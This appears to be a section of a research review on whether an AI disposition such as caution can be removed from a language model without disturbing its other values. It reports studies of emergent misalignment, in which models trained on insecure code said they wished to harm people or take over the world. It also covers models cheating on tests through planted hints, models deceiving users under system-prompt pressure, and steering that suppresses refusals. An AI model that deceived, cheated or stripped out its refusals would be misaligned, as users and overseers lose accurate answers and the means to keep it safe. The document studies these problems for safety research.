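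The parts that the prompted and unprompted directions share also form a low-dimensional space, like the trait directions discussed earlier. Two components accounted for 72.5% of the variance among the ten values, and the values were arranged similarly to the circle in Schwartz's theory, where compatible values are neighbours and conflicting ones lie on opposite sides. Removing one value's direction is therefore likely to affect its neighbours, with or without prompting.

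### Removal when the weights vary

Weights that vary with context can be compatible with separability, as can holism about reasons. If the ratio of helpfulness to honesty is 2:1 in casual settings and 1:2 in professional ones, separability requires only that removing caution leave both ratios unchanged.

But the model also has to compute the setting from the request x. If c(x) is the setting it computes, the weights in the formula are w₁(c(x)), w₂(c(x)) and so on.

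Removing caution should set its weight to zero in every setting. For the rest of the model's conduct to stay the same, both the other weights in each setting and c(x) must stay the same. The condition on c(x) is easy to overlook because a change in c(x) changes the balance that applies to a request without changing any of the weights.

Suppose casual and professional requests are equally common. Helpfulness has a weight of 2 in casual settings and 1 in professional ones, and honesty has the reverse. Both average 1.5, so the ratio of the average weights is 1. Now suppose that removing caution makes the network treat 30% of professional requests as casual. The casual weights then apply to 65% of all requests and the professional weights to 35%:

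average weight of helpfulness = 0.65 × 2 + 0.35 × 1 = 1.65

average weight of honesty = 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 2 = 1.35

The ratio rises from 1 to 1.22, even though no weight within either setting has changed.

The effect is larger among professional requests alone. Complying with the request for an exaggerated cover letter scores 1 on helpfulness and −1 on honesty. With the professional weights, the log-odds of complying are −1 and the probability is 0.27. With the casual weights, the log-odds are 1 and the probability is 0.73. After the removal, the model complies with 0.7 × 0.27 + 0.3 × 0.73, or about 41%, of such requests. A developer who saw compliance rise from 27% to 41% would probably conclude that honesty had become less important to the model.

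Further tests could distinguish the two explanations. If honesty's weight had fallen in all professional settings, compliance should rise moderately on most requests of this kind, whereas if the network misclassifies the setting, compliance should change a lot on some requests and not at all on others. Another test is to state the setting in the prompt. If the old balance returns when the user writes that the letter is for a real job application, the weights were probably intact. A classifier trained on the original model's activations could also check whether the edited model still distinguishes the two settings, though it might fail on activations that the edit has changed.

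If most of the cautious answers used to compute the caution direction come from medical or legal conversations, the direction also captures some of the difference between professional and casual settings. Projecting it out would then remove part of the signal that determines which weights the later layers use. Balancing the cautious and incautious answers by setting should reduce this contamination.

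If the model uses caution itself to recognise a professional setting, even a perfectly clean removal of caution changes c(x). The developer could then try to restore that signal separately, or state the setting in the system prompt.

### Traits that follow from one character

In the cases so far, the model misread its setting and weighed its values differently as a result. A more far-reaching possibility is that the model's dispositions depend on a single representation of what kind of character is speaking. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post on Anthropic's alignment research blog, sets out this view. In learning to predict text, a language model learns to imitate many characters, from real people to fictional robots. Later training narrows these to one, the "Assistant", and the model's conduct then follows largely from that character's traits.

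This view predicts that teaching a model to give answer y to input x will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer, including in ways the example doesn't cover.

An invented population of characters shows what this could mean for removal. Suppose the model's imitation of the Assistant draws on three of them:

| Character | Cautious | Honest | Share before | Share after training against caution |
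|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful adviser | Yes | Yes | 70% | 0% |
| Blunt expert | No | Yes | 20% | 67% |
| Swindler | No | No | 10% | 33% |

A developer trains the model on incautious answers, which rule out the careful adviser. The other two keep their relative shares, so the blunt expert now makes up two thirds of the total and the swindler one third. The share of honest characters falls from 90% to 67%, although none of the training examples was dishonest. The developer could avoid this by using examples that a swindler would be unlikely to write, such as incautious answers that admit the risks.

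Marks and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a developer wants a model to keep its system prompt confidential. They predict that training the model to say it doesn't know what the prompt contains would make the Assistant more willing to lie, because that statement is false. Training it to say that it can't share the contents should avoid this.

A related prediction is that training a model not to claim that it deserves moral consideration may produce a character that still holds this view but conceals it. The developer would have removed the statements but added a tendency to deceive. These predictions come from the theory, not from experiments, but they are unusually relevant to separability because they concern training a behaviour away.

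### Emergent misalignment as evidence

The best-known evidence for this view is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues described in *Nature* in January 2026. They found that training a model on a narrow bad behaviour can change its conduct very broadly. Marks and colleagues recount that a model trained to write insecure code for simple programming tasks later expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. The programming examples contained nothing about either. The persona selection model predicts this kind of change because someone who secretly puts vulnerabilities into other people's code is less likely to be a decent, competent assistant.

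A variation on the experiment supports this explanation. If the user's prompt in each training example explicitly asks for insecure code, training on the same code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting. A cooperative assistant would write insecure code on request. The result is hard to explain if the code damages the model's other values directly.

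Evidence from inside a model supports the same conclusion. Marks and colleagues describe a study of GPT-4o that found a sparse autoencoder feature that became more active in the misaligned versions. Its discoverers called it a "toxic persona" feature, and steering with it strengthened or weakened misaligned behaviour. In ordinary text, it was active on quotations from morally questionable characters. So one component seems to influence many harmful dispositions, and it probably existed before the training on narrow examples.

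Still, emergent misalignment comes from adding a bad disposition, whereas the separability assumption is about removing one, and the effects need not mirror each other. Feng, Zhao and colleagues found that adding and subtracting the same personality vector could have very different effects, and the maze vectors worked in only one direction. Removal could also be milder because we can often infer less about a character from the lack of a trait than from its presence. For example, someone who sabotages other people's work is probably not trustworthy, but someone who never flatters could be kind or cruel.

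The prediction about training doesn't apply directly to removal by projection, which uses no training examples from which the model could learn a new character. But projection could still have a similar effect while the model runs. Marks and colleagues cite work in which examples of a trait in the conversation shift the same persona vectors that training shifts. If an edited model gives one reckless answer, that answer becomes part of the text it continues, and a reckless character may then be the most likely author of the next one. The model could therefore stay honest in single answers but become less honest over a long conversation.

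A strong version of the view, in which every trait follows from one character, doesn't fit all the evidence. Khindkar and Povarova suppressed a model's refusals of harmful requests, but it still refused questions about itself. The inventive and nervous vectors also hardly affected each other's traits. If each edit had selected a whole new character, more should have changed. However, most of these edits were to activations, and the theory's clearest predictions are about training.

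Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the theory is. They discuss the possibility that a model has goals of its own apart from any character it imitates, in which case the Assistant's traits wouldn't fully explain its behavior. They also warn that the internal evidence may be biased, because representations that a model learned from ordinary text may be easier to interpret than those it acquired later. Researchers would then find the representations that support the theory and miss the others.

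### Asking for a different character

If traits come in whole characters, changing one through a prompt should also change the traits that usually accompany it. Feng, Fang and Evans (2026) tested this in *The Illusion of Debiasing*, using GPT-4o-mini, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.2. Their prompts told a model to act as someone high or low in one of the six dimensions of the HEXACO personality framework: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. The model then filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire 15 times per prompt.

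For each prompt, the researchers divided the change in every other trait by the change in the target trait, both in human standard deviations. If a prompt lowers honesty-humility by 2 and agreeableness by 1, for example, the ratio is 0.5. They compared these ratios with how the traits vary together among 25,914 people. The error is the average gap between the model's ratios and the human ones. The cosine similarity shows whether the other traits moved in a human-like pattern, regardless of how far:

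| Model | Error, low prompts | Error, high prompts | Similarity, low prompts | Similarity, high prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.55 | −0.29 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.57 | about 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.55 | −0.11 |

Prompts that lowered a trait changed the others in a moderately human-like pattern in all three models, roughly as expected if the prompt brought out a whole character. Prompts that raised a trait also changed the others, but not in a human-like way. This second result counts somewhat against the persona selection model, at least if most of the available characters resemble real people.

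Part of the asymmetry could come from the method. If a model already scores high on a trait, a prompt to score higher barely raises the score, and dividing by such a small change exaggerates the side effects. LLaMA's conscientiousness rose by only 0.008 standard deviations under the high prompt, so the researchers left that case out. But they found the same broad pattern in a comparison without the division, so the method is unlikely to explain all of the asymmetry.

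Lowering a trait is closer to removing it than raising the trait is, so the results from the low prompts are more worrying for separability. They don't show how large the side effects of removal would be, because the error measures only the distance from the human pattern. A low prompt also tells the model to show the opposite of a trait, not just to lack it, much as subtracting too large a multiple of a trait direction produces the opposite. The six scores come from a model describing the character it was told to play, and its descriptions may not match how it resolves a conflict between two values.

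The study also includes three tests of social bias that don't rely on self-description. In one, the models answered questions about people in ambiguous situations, where the right answer was always that the text doesn't give enough information. The bias score runs from −100 to 100 and is positive when a model's mistakes tend to follow stereotypes. In LLaMA, the prompt for low honesty-humility gave the highest average of any condition, 54.5. It raised the score for questions about physical appearance from 86.7 without a persona to 100. In DeepSeek, bias appeared mostly in questions about age, whatever the persona. A request for less honesty can therefore make a model rely more on stereotypes, but how much seems to depend on the model.

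A similar comparison could test whether removal also changes the model's character. Researchers would remove caution from one copy of a model by projection and from another by training, and prompt a third to play an incautious person. They would give all three the same conflicts between helpfulness and honesty. If the projected and trained copies shifted in the same direction as the prompted one, across several pairs of values, a change of character would be a likely explanation. If only the trained copy did, researchers would first change its training examples.

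## Experiments that remove one disposition and measure the others

The following experiments suppress or shift one disposition and measure how often or how strongly others appear when each is tested alone. None of them is the most direct test of separability, which would remove one value from a model and then give the model conflicts among the others.

A change in the level of another disposition can still be evidence against separability. For example, if removing a model's tendency to refuse makes it more sycophantic on questions it would never have refused, the removal has changed something besides refusal. Unchanged levels are much weaker evidence for separability, because the model could still resolve conflicts between its remaining dispositions differently.

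### Removing a direction

*Value Entanglement* tests whether models distinguish between moral, grammatical and economic good. The researchers wrote 17 sentences about actions, ranging from donating a kidney to selling counterfeit cancer medication. They made four versions of each with different numbers of grammatical mistakes, and four more that mention an irrelevant object, such as a cheap or an expensive watch. Models then rated the sentences from −10 to 10 for one kind of good at a time. Each action appears with every level of grammar and price, so its morality shouldn't affect the other two ratings.

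In many models, moral judgments influenced ratings of grammar and economic value. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop a grammar rating of −3.77. Its economic ratings correlated at 0.73 with human ratings of the action's morality, far more than with the object's price. Grammar and price barely affected the moral ratings.

The researchers then edited the direction for morality, which they had computed from sentences about good and bad actions. Plain projection was unreliable here, so they reversed the component along this direction, one layer at a time. Doing this in the middle layers lowered the correlation between Qwen's moral ratings and human ones from 0.92 to 0.68. At the best layer, it raised the correlation between economic ratings and real prices from 0.20 to 0.55. Grammar ratings also improved with edits to the middle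 layers, though the effect varied by layer. Ratings of unrelated properties, such as animal size, did not change consistently. Two other open models gave similar results.

Some of the improvement in the economic ratings would occur even if the model gave price the same weight as before. Suppose each economic rating is the sum of a moral part, a price part and unrelated noise. If the moral part has a correlation of 0.73 with the rating, it accounts for 53% of the variance (0.73²). Deleting it and changing nothing else would raise the correlation with price from 0.20 to 0.20/√0.47, or about 0.29. The observed 0.55 is much higher, so price may have gained influence, or the noise may have decreased. But choosing the best of many layers exaggerates the gain, and the experiment reversed the moral component, while this calculation assumes it was deleted.

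The experiment tested only the level of each disposition. The model never had to weigh grammar against price, so the balance between those two could have changed unnoticed. The model also kept much of its moral judgement, since a correlation of 0.68 is still fairly strong.

The number of parameters had almost no correlation with how strongly morality affected the other ratings (0.03 for grammar and −0.08 for price). The researchers take this as a sign that superposition isn't the cause. Morality did not affect the closed models' grammar ratings, but it did affect price ratings in some of them.

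Removing refusal has less welcome side effects than the improvements seen in Qwen. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to make each model refuse less, show less bias or make up fewer facts. It measured the effects on 18 datasets in areas such as reasoning, sycophancy and moral judgement. The two methods that suppressed refusal best used the direction given by the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests. One projected this direction out of the activations at every layer, and the other set the component along it to a level typical of harmless requests.

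Siu and colleagues summarise the side effects in a single number:

entanglement = √(mean of (y′ − y)²)

Here y is a dataset's score before steering, y′ is its score afterwards, and the mean covers every dataset outside the area the researchers meant to change. Large changes count for more than small ones. If one of ten datasets changes by 20 points and the rest stay the same, the entanglement is 6.3 points, the same as if all ten had changed by 6.3. Chance fluctuations in the scores also push entanglement above zero.

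This study also tested only levels, because its entanglement measure ignores the direction of each change and is therefore a poor guide to relative weighting. Entanglement is 10 if the scores for honesty and helpfulness both fall by 10 points. It is also 10 if one rises by 10 and the other falls by 10, though that would be a much clearer sign that their balance had shifted.

Suppressing refusal changed the scores in nearly every other area. The most consistent changes were that the models became more sycophantic and tried harder to prolong conversations. Presumably few of the prompts that test for these behaviours call for a refusal, so the changes are evidence against separability, as a change on the exaggerated cover letter would be. Llama also became much worse at moral judgement and agreed more often with toxic statements, while Qwen hardly changed in either respect. In the worst case,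 performance on short moral dilemmas fell by 26%.

By contrast, steering barely affected reasoning, where average entanglement stayed below 2% whichever disposition the researchers steered. A developer who tested only reasoning would have missed nearly all of the damage. The standard procedure also makes this result more likely, because it discards any setting that changes the model's predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount. Without this filter, steering against refusal or made-up facts was more effective, but the entanglement often more than doubled.

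Some side effects had no obvious connection to the target. Steering against answers that contradict a given text moved Gemma's political opinions to the left and Llama's to the right. Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as one possible cause of such effects but did not test it.

They also tried an edit that turns on only when a prompt's activations resemble a reference vector. It suppressed refusal about as well as unfiltered steering, with side effects close to those of the filtered version. This design helps separability because the edit stays off when caution is irrelevant, as in the cover letter request. The original model then answers, so the balance between helpfulness and honesty can't change. The design doesn't protect that balance when the removed value is relevant too, as with the leaflet that sells a risky remedy. Prompts about bias also looked so much like ordinary instructions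 that the edit turned on when it shouldn't have.

### Resisting pressure and accepting evidence

Sycophancy is an obvious candidate for removal, but a model that stops giving in to users may also stop learning from them. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested this in four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. (This is a different team from the one that masked value heads.)

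Each test had two turns. If the model's first answer was right, the user proposed a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. Giving up the right answer counted as "unsupported yielding". If the first answer was wrong, the user supplied a reference note that supported the right one, and switching to it counted as "rational updating". In a second version of the updating test, the user presented the same note as their own claim. Before any intervention, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct yielded in 70.5% of cases on average and updated in 60.7% with the reference note and 53.9% with the user's claim.

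The researchers then used preference training, which raises the probability of one answer relative to another, to teach the models to keep correct answers under pressure. These are the changes for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points:

| Questions | Yielding | Updating, reference note | Updating, user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| Lesser-known facts (PopQA) | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
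| Fact-checking (EX-FEVER) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Maths problems (AQuA) | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |

On the fact-checking questions, the model's updating on evidence fell more than its yielding did. It seems to have learned to stick to its answer whatever the user says. On PopQA, yielding fell by 41.9 points while updating improved, so the loss of updating isn't inevitable.

In the two Llama models and Gemma-3-4B, the training reduced yielding in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. In nine of them, updating got worse on at least one of the two measures. Some of these losses were tiny, one of them only 1.2 points, so the count makes the trade-off look more uniform than it was. Qwen3-8B yielded in only 17.1% of cases before the training, which made it yield more on every dataset. Training on both goals at once helped, but in seven of the sixteen combinations the two behaviours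 still did not improve together.

To find out why, Ma and colleagues computed a direction for each behaviour. The two directions overlapped by about 0.6 on average, with a range of 0.40 to 0.84 across models and datasets. Projecting out one direction would therefore remove between 16% and 71% of the other's contribution. The two behaviours also shared 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons that mattered most for each on TruthfulQA, depending on the model.

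However, part of this overlap probably comes from how the researchers computed the directions. They subtracted the activations before any follow-up message from those after the user applied pressure or offered evidence. Both directions therefore include whatever changes when the user sends any reply, and even "thank you" would probably cause some of that change. Subtracting the activations after a neutral reply instead would remove this shared part and show how much overlap is left.

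Ma and colleagues also steered the models on TruthfulQA, with and without making the two directions perpendicular. They counted a setting as selective if yielding did not increase and both measures of updating improved. Making the directions perpendicular raised the number of selective settings from 5 to 10 out of 36. This is weak evidence, because 4.5 settings would qualify by chance if each of the three scores were equally likely to rise or fall independently, and 9 would if the two updating scores always moved together. The best result for Gemma came from the original directions, and the best for Qwen left yielding unchanged.

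Updating differs from genuine agreement, so these findings need not contradict those of Vennemeyer and colleagues, who could steer sycophantic agreement with little effect on genuine agreement. In their experiment, the model already had the right answer, so it could tell the two kinds of agreement apart by comparing the user's claim with that answer. In the updating test, the model starts with a wrong answer, and the user's message conflicts with it whether the message contains evidence or mere pressure. The model can then distinguish the two cases only by the quality of the message.

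Both results could therefore hold in the same model. An edit that makes a model rely more on its existing beliefs would reduce sycophancy and leave genuine agreement intact, but it would also make the model worse at updating those beliefs. *Room to Reconsider* fits this explanation, since steering a Qwen model against caving also stopped it from correcting its mistakes. A developer who removed sycophancy and then checked only whether the model still agreed with true statements could easily miss this damage.

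Ma and colleagues measured levels, though updating is closer to a weight than most of the behaviours in these experiments, because it depends on how much weight a model gives evidence relative to its earlier answer. They didn't vary the strength of the evidence, so their results can't distinguish a model that needs better evidence than before from one that doesn't respond to evidence at all. Reference notes ranging from a vague hint to conclusive proof would distinguish the two.

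### Which other values move

Developers could plan for side effects if they could predict them. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, tried to do this with a graph. An arrow from one value to another means that changing the first should change the second. They used 17 values and related traits from psychological questionnaires, such as achievement, empathy and social cynicism.

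One study changed the values of Gemma-2B-IT and Llama3-8B-IT either by telling the model to play a person with a certain job and personality type or by multiplying one sparse autoencoder feature by 100. A standard algorithm then inferred the arrows between values in a graph from how the questionnaire scores varied together. For comparison, GPT-4o drew a reference graph based on Schwartz's theory of human values.

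To test the graphs, Kang and colleagues used new roles and new questions. They took the cases in which steering had changed a given value and counted how often each of the other values changed as well:

| Model and method | Inferred graph, expected to change | Inferred graph, not expected | Reference graph, expected to change | Reference graph, not expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, roles | 69% | 56% | 51% | 60% |
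| Gemma, features | 57% | 51% | 43% | 53% |
| Llama, roles | 57% | 47% | 45% | 50% |
| Llama, features | 74% | 46% | 49% | 55% |

The inferred graph did better than chance, but the difference was large only for features in Llama. The reference graph did worse than chance, because the values it predicted would change did so less often than the others. For these two small models, then, human intuitions about which values belong together were a bad guide to which side effects to test for.

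Even the values that should have stayed the same according to the inferred graph changed about half the time. This is some evidence against separability, but Kang and colleagues counted any difference in a score as a change, however small, and multiplying a feature by 100 is a drastic intervention. They also measured the levels of individual values, and most of their interventions did not aim to remove anything.

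*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) later found that side effects can follow Schwartz's theory after all. The researchers steered models towards each of 20 values in an extended version of the theory and measured the other 19. The theory arranges values in a circle, with benevolence close to universalism and self-direction far from conformity. When the researchers computed steering directions from average activations, steering towards one value tended to strengthen its neighbours and weaken the values opposite it.

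The side effects depended heavily on the method. Other methods, which learn a direction by directly optimising the model's answers, controlled the intended value about as well, but their side effects had little to do with the circle. A developer therefore can't predict an edit's side effects from how well it works on its target.

A value that seems to weaken may only have risen less than the others, because Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average effect of steering towards each value and the average change in each measured value before looking for the pattern. The directions also matched the circle less well after assistant training. In Qwen3.5-9B, the best method's correlation with the theory fell from 0.51 in the base version to 0.33 in the assistant version.

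If subtracting a direction reversed the effect of adding it, removing benevolence would weaken universalism and strengthen the values on the opposite side of the circle. That shift in balance would contradict separability. But the study only steered towards values, and it too measured them one at a time.

### Removal by training

The adapters that were trained to lower agreeableness unexpectedly made a model comply with more harmful requests. Training can also introduce dispositions that a developer later wants to remove. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes experiments that fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on flawed data. One dataset contained only maths problems with mistakes in the answers, yet training on it made a model more malicious, more sycophantic and more likely to make things up.

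The researchers compared two remedies. The first was to subtract the trait's direction after fine-tuning, while the model wrote its answers. This reversed the change in personality but lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The second was to add the direction during fine-tuning and leave it out afterwards. The added direction helps the model fit the flawed data, so fine-tuning needs to change its weights less. This limited the unwanted traits with little or no loss in general knowledge. Developers have also reported suppressing internal representations in frontier models during safety testing, so the approach isn't confined to small open models.

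The training-time method is attractive in practice, but it prevents a model from acquiring a trait instead of removing one it already has. It therefore doesn't show how a model behaves after losing an established disposition that its other dispositions may depend on. Anthropic reports the method's side effects on general knowledge, which are weak evidence of how the model weighs its other dispositions against each other.

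A low score for the unwanted behaviour can also be misleading, as He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, found. They taught Qwen3-4B to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to a wrong answer, then compared several ways to stop it. Cheating means here that a model answers a question correctly without the hint but switches to the planted answer with it:

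| Method | Cheating | Correct answers with a hint present |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 9.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions | 3.9% | 45.6% |
| The paper's own method | 1.6% | 48.1% |

Gradient ascent trains a model to make cheating answers less likely, without training it toward any particular replacement. It gave the lowest rate of cheating, but only because the model almost never answered correctly when a hint was present. The method proposed by He and colleagues, which includes training the model to recover from the beginning of a cheating answer, worked better. They also tested whether the cheating returned after further training, but their criteria did not include the model's other values.

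*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) provides the clearest evidence about another disposition. It studies two 32-billion-parameter models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Both models sometimes deceived users under pressure. For example, QwQ knew where Concorde was built but confirmed a user's wrong guess when instructed in its system prompt to please the user.

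One remedy for deception under pressure is to record how models answer without the pressure, then train them to give the same answers with it. This removed almost all of the deception, but it also made the models worse at following harmless instructions in the system prompt and at keeping secrets entrusted to them, and they stopped mentioning the pressure in their reasoning. Tang and Khanna call this "context blindness". The models had produced the training answers without seeing the system prompt, so training on those answers taught them to ignore it.

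Keeping a secret is a different disposition from not deceiving, and a developer would probably want to preserve it. Neither the rate of deception nor a standard test of ability would have revealed the loss. The cause resembles the earlier example of a model that misreads its setting after losing caution. The models had stopped acting on the text that identified what was confidential, which does not necessarily mean they valued confidentiality less.

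Tang and Khanna fixed the problem with two changes, neither of which was enough alone. They added a short passage to the reasoning in each training example, in which the model acknowledges the pressure and decides not to let it affect the answer. They also mixed in examples of legitimate system prompts, including some that told the model to keep secrets. Deception fell from 50–67% to 1.0–2.5%, while the models followed instructions and kept secrets as well as before.

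In at least these two models, training can remove most of a disposition while keeping related dispositions at their old levels. But the researchers had to know which related dispositions were at risk and include examples of them, so any they overlooked would have had no such protection. The tests also measured only the level of each disposition, such as whether a model keeps a secret, and not how the model weighs the secret against, say, a user's safety.

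The removal was also easy to reverse, as ten steps of fine-tuning on deceptive answers restored most of the deception. Tang and Khanna could make the removal resist such an attack, but the models then made less use of their context. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes earlier evidence that preference training against toxic language leaves the vectors that promote it largely in place, and that small changes elsewhere steer activations around them. This may help explain why removal by training can be so shallow. If training only bypassed caution in this way, caution might still support other values that depend on it, and a test of the trained model would be poor evidence about a model that really lacked caution.

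Training can sometimes separate two behaviours when adjusting a steering vector does not. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on three profiles, each of which links two behaviours. It then used unlearning to make one behaviour in each pair less likely and fine-tuned the model again. Afterwards, the unlearned behaviour appeared in none of the responses and the other appeared in 98% to 100%. A separate experiment removed the component along one behaviour's direction from the other's steering vector, but the vector could still bring out both behaviours.

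That result is encouraging, but the last round of fine-tuning apparently aimed to bring out the surviving behaviour, so the behaviour's high rate doesn't show that it would have survived without that training. The model had also acquired both behaviours only recently, and values that developed together throughout a model's training may be much harder to separate.

### Trade-offs between two values

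None of these experiments removed a value and then measured trade-offs among the remaining ones, though such a study may exist elsewhere. The closest studies measure conflicts between two values while steering the model, but they don't remove a third.

*Model vs. User* (2026) tracks pairs of conflicting values through conversations between an assistant and a simulated user. A classifier scores each value from the assistant's activations, and the paper reports the difference between the two scores. It acknowledges that this difference can't show whether one value has risen, the other has fallen or both have changed. The difference could therefore mislead after a value is removed. Suppose helpfulness scores 0.8 and honesty 0.4, and removing caution halves both. The difference falls from 0.4 to 0.2, which looks like a shift towards honesty, although helpfulness still scores twice as high.

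Steering can also affect two conflicting values unevenly. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) reports experiments that steered two values, each at its own strength. When the values conflicted, models tended to favour one instead of settling in between. For example, conformity dominated hedonism. The levels of two values measured separately may therefore be a poor guide to which one a model will favour when they conflict.

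Researchers could test separability with the dilemmas that Han and colleagues wrote, each of which puts two values in conflict. Instead of strengthening one of those two values, they would remove a third that is irrelevant to the dilemma and check whether the model still makes the same choices.
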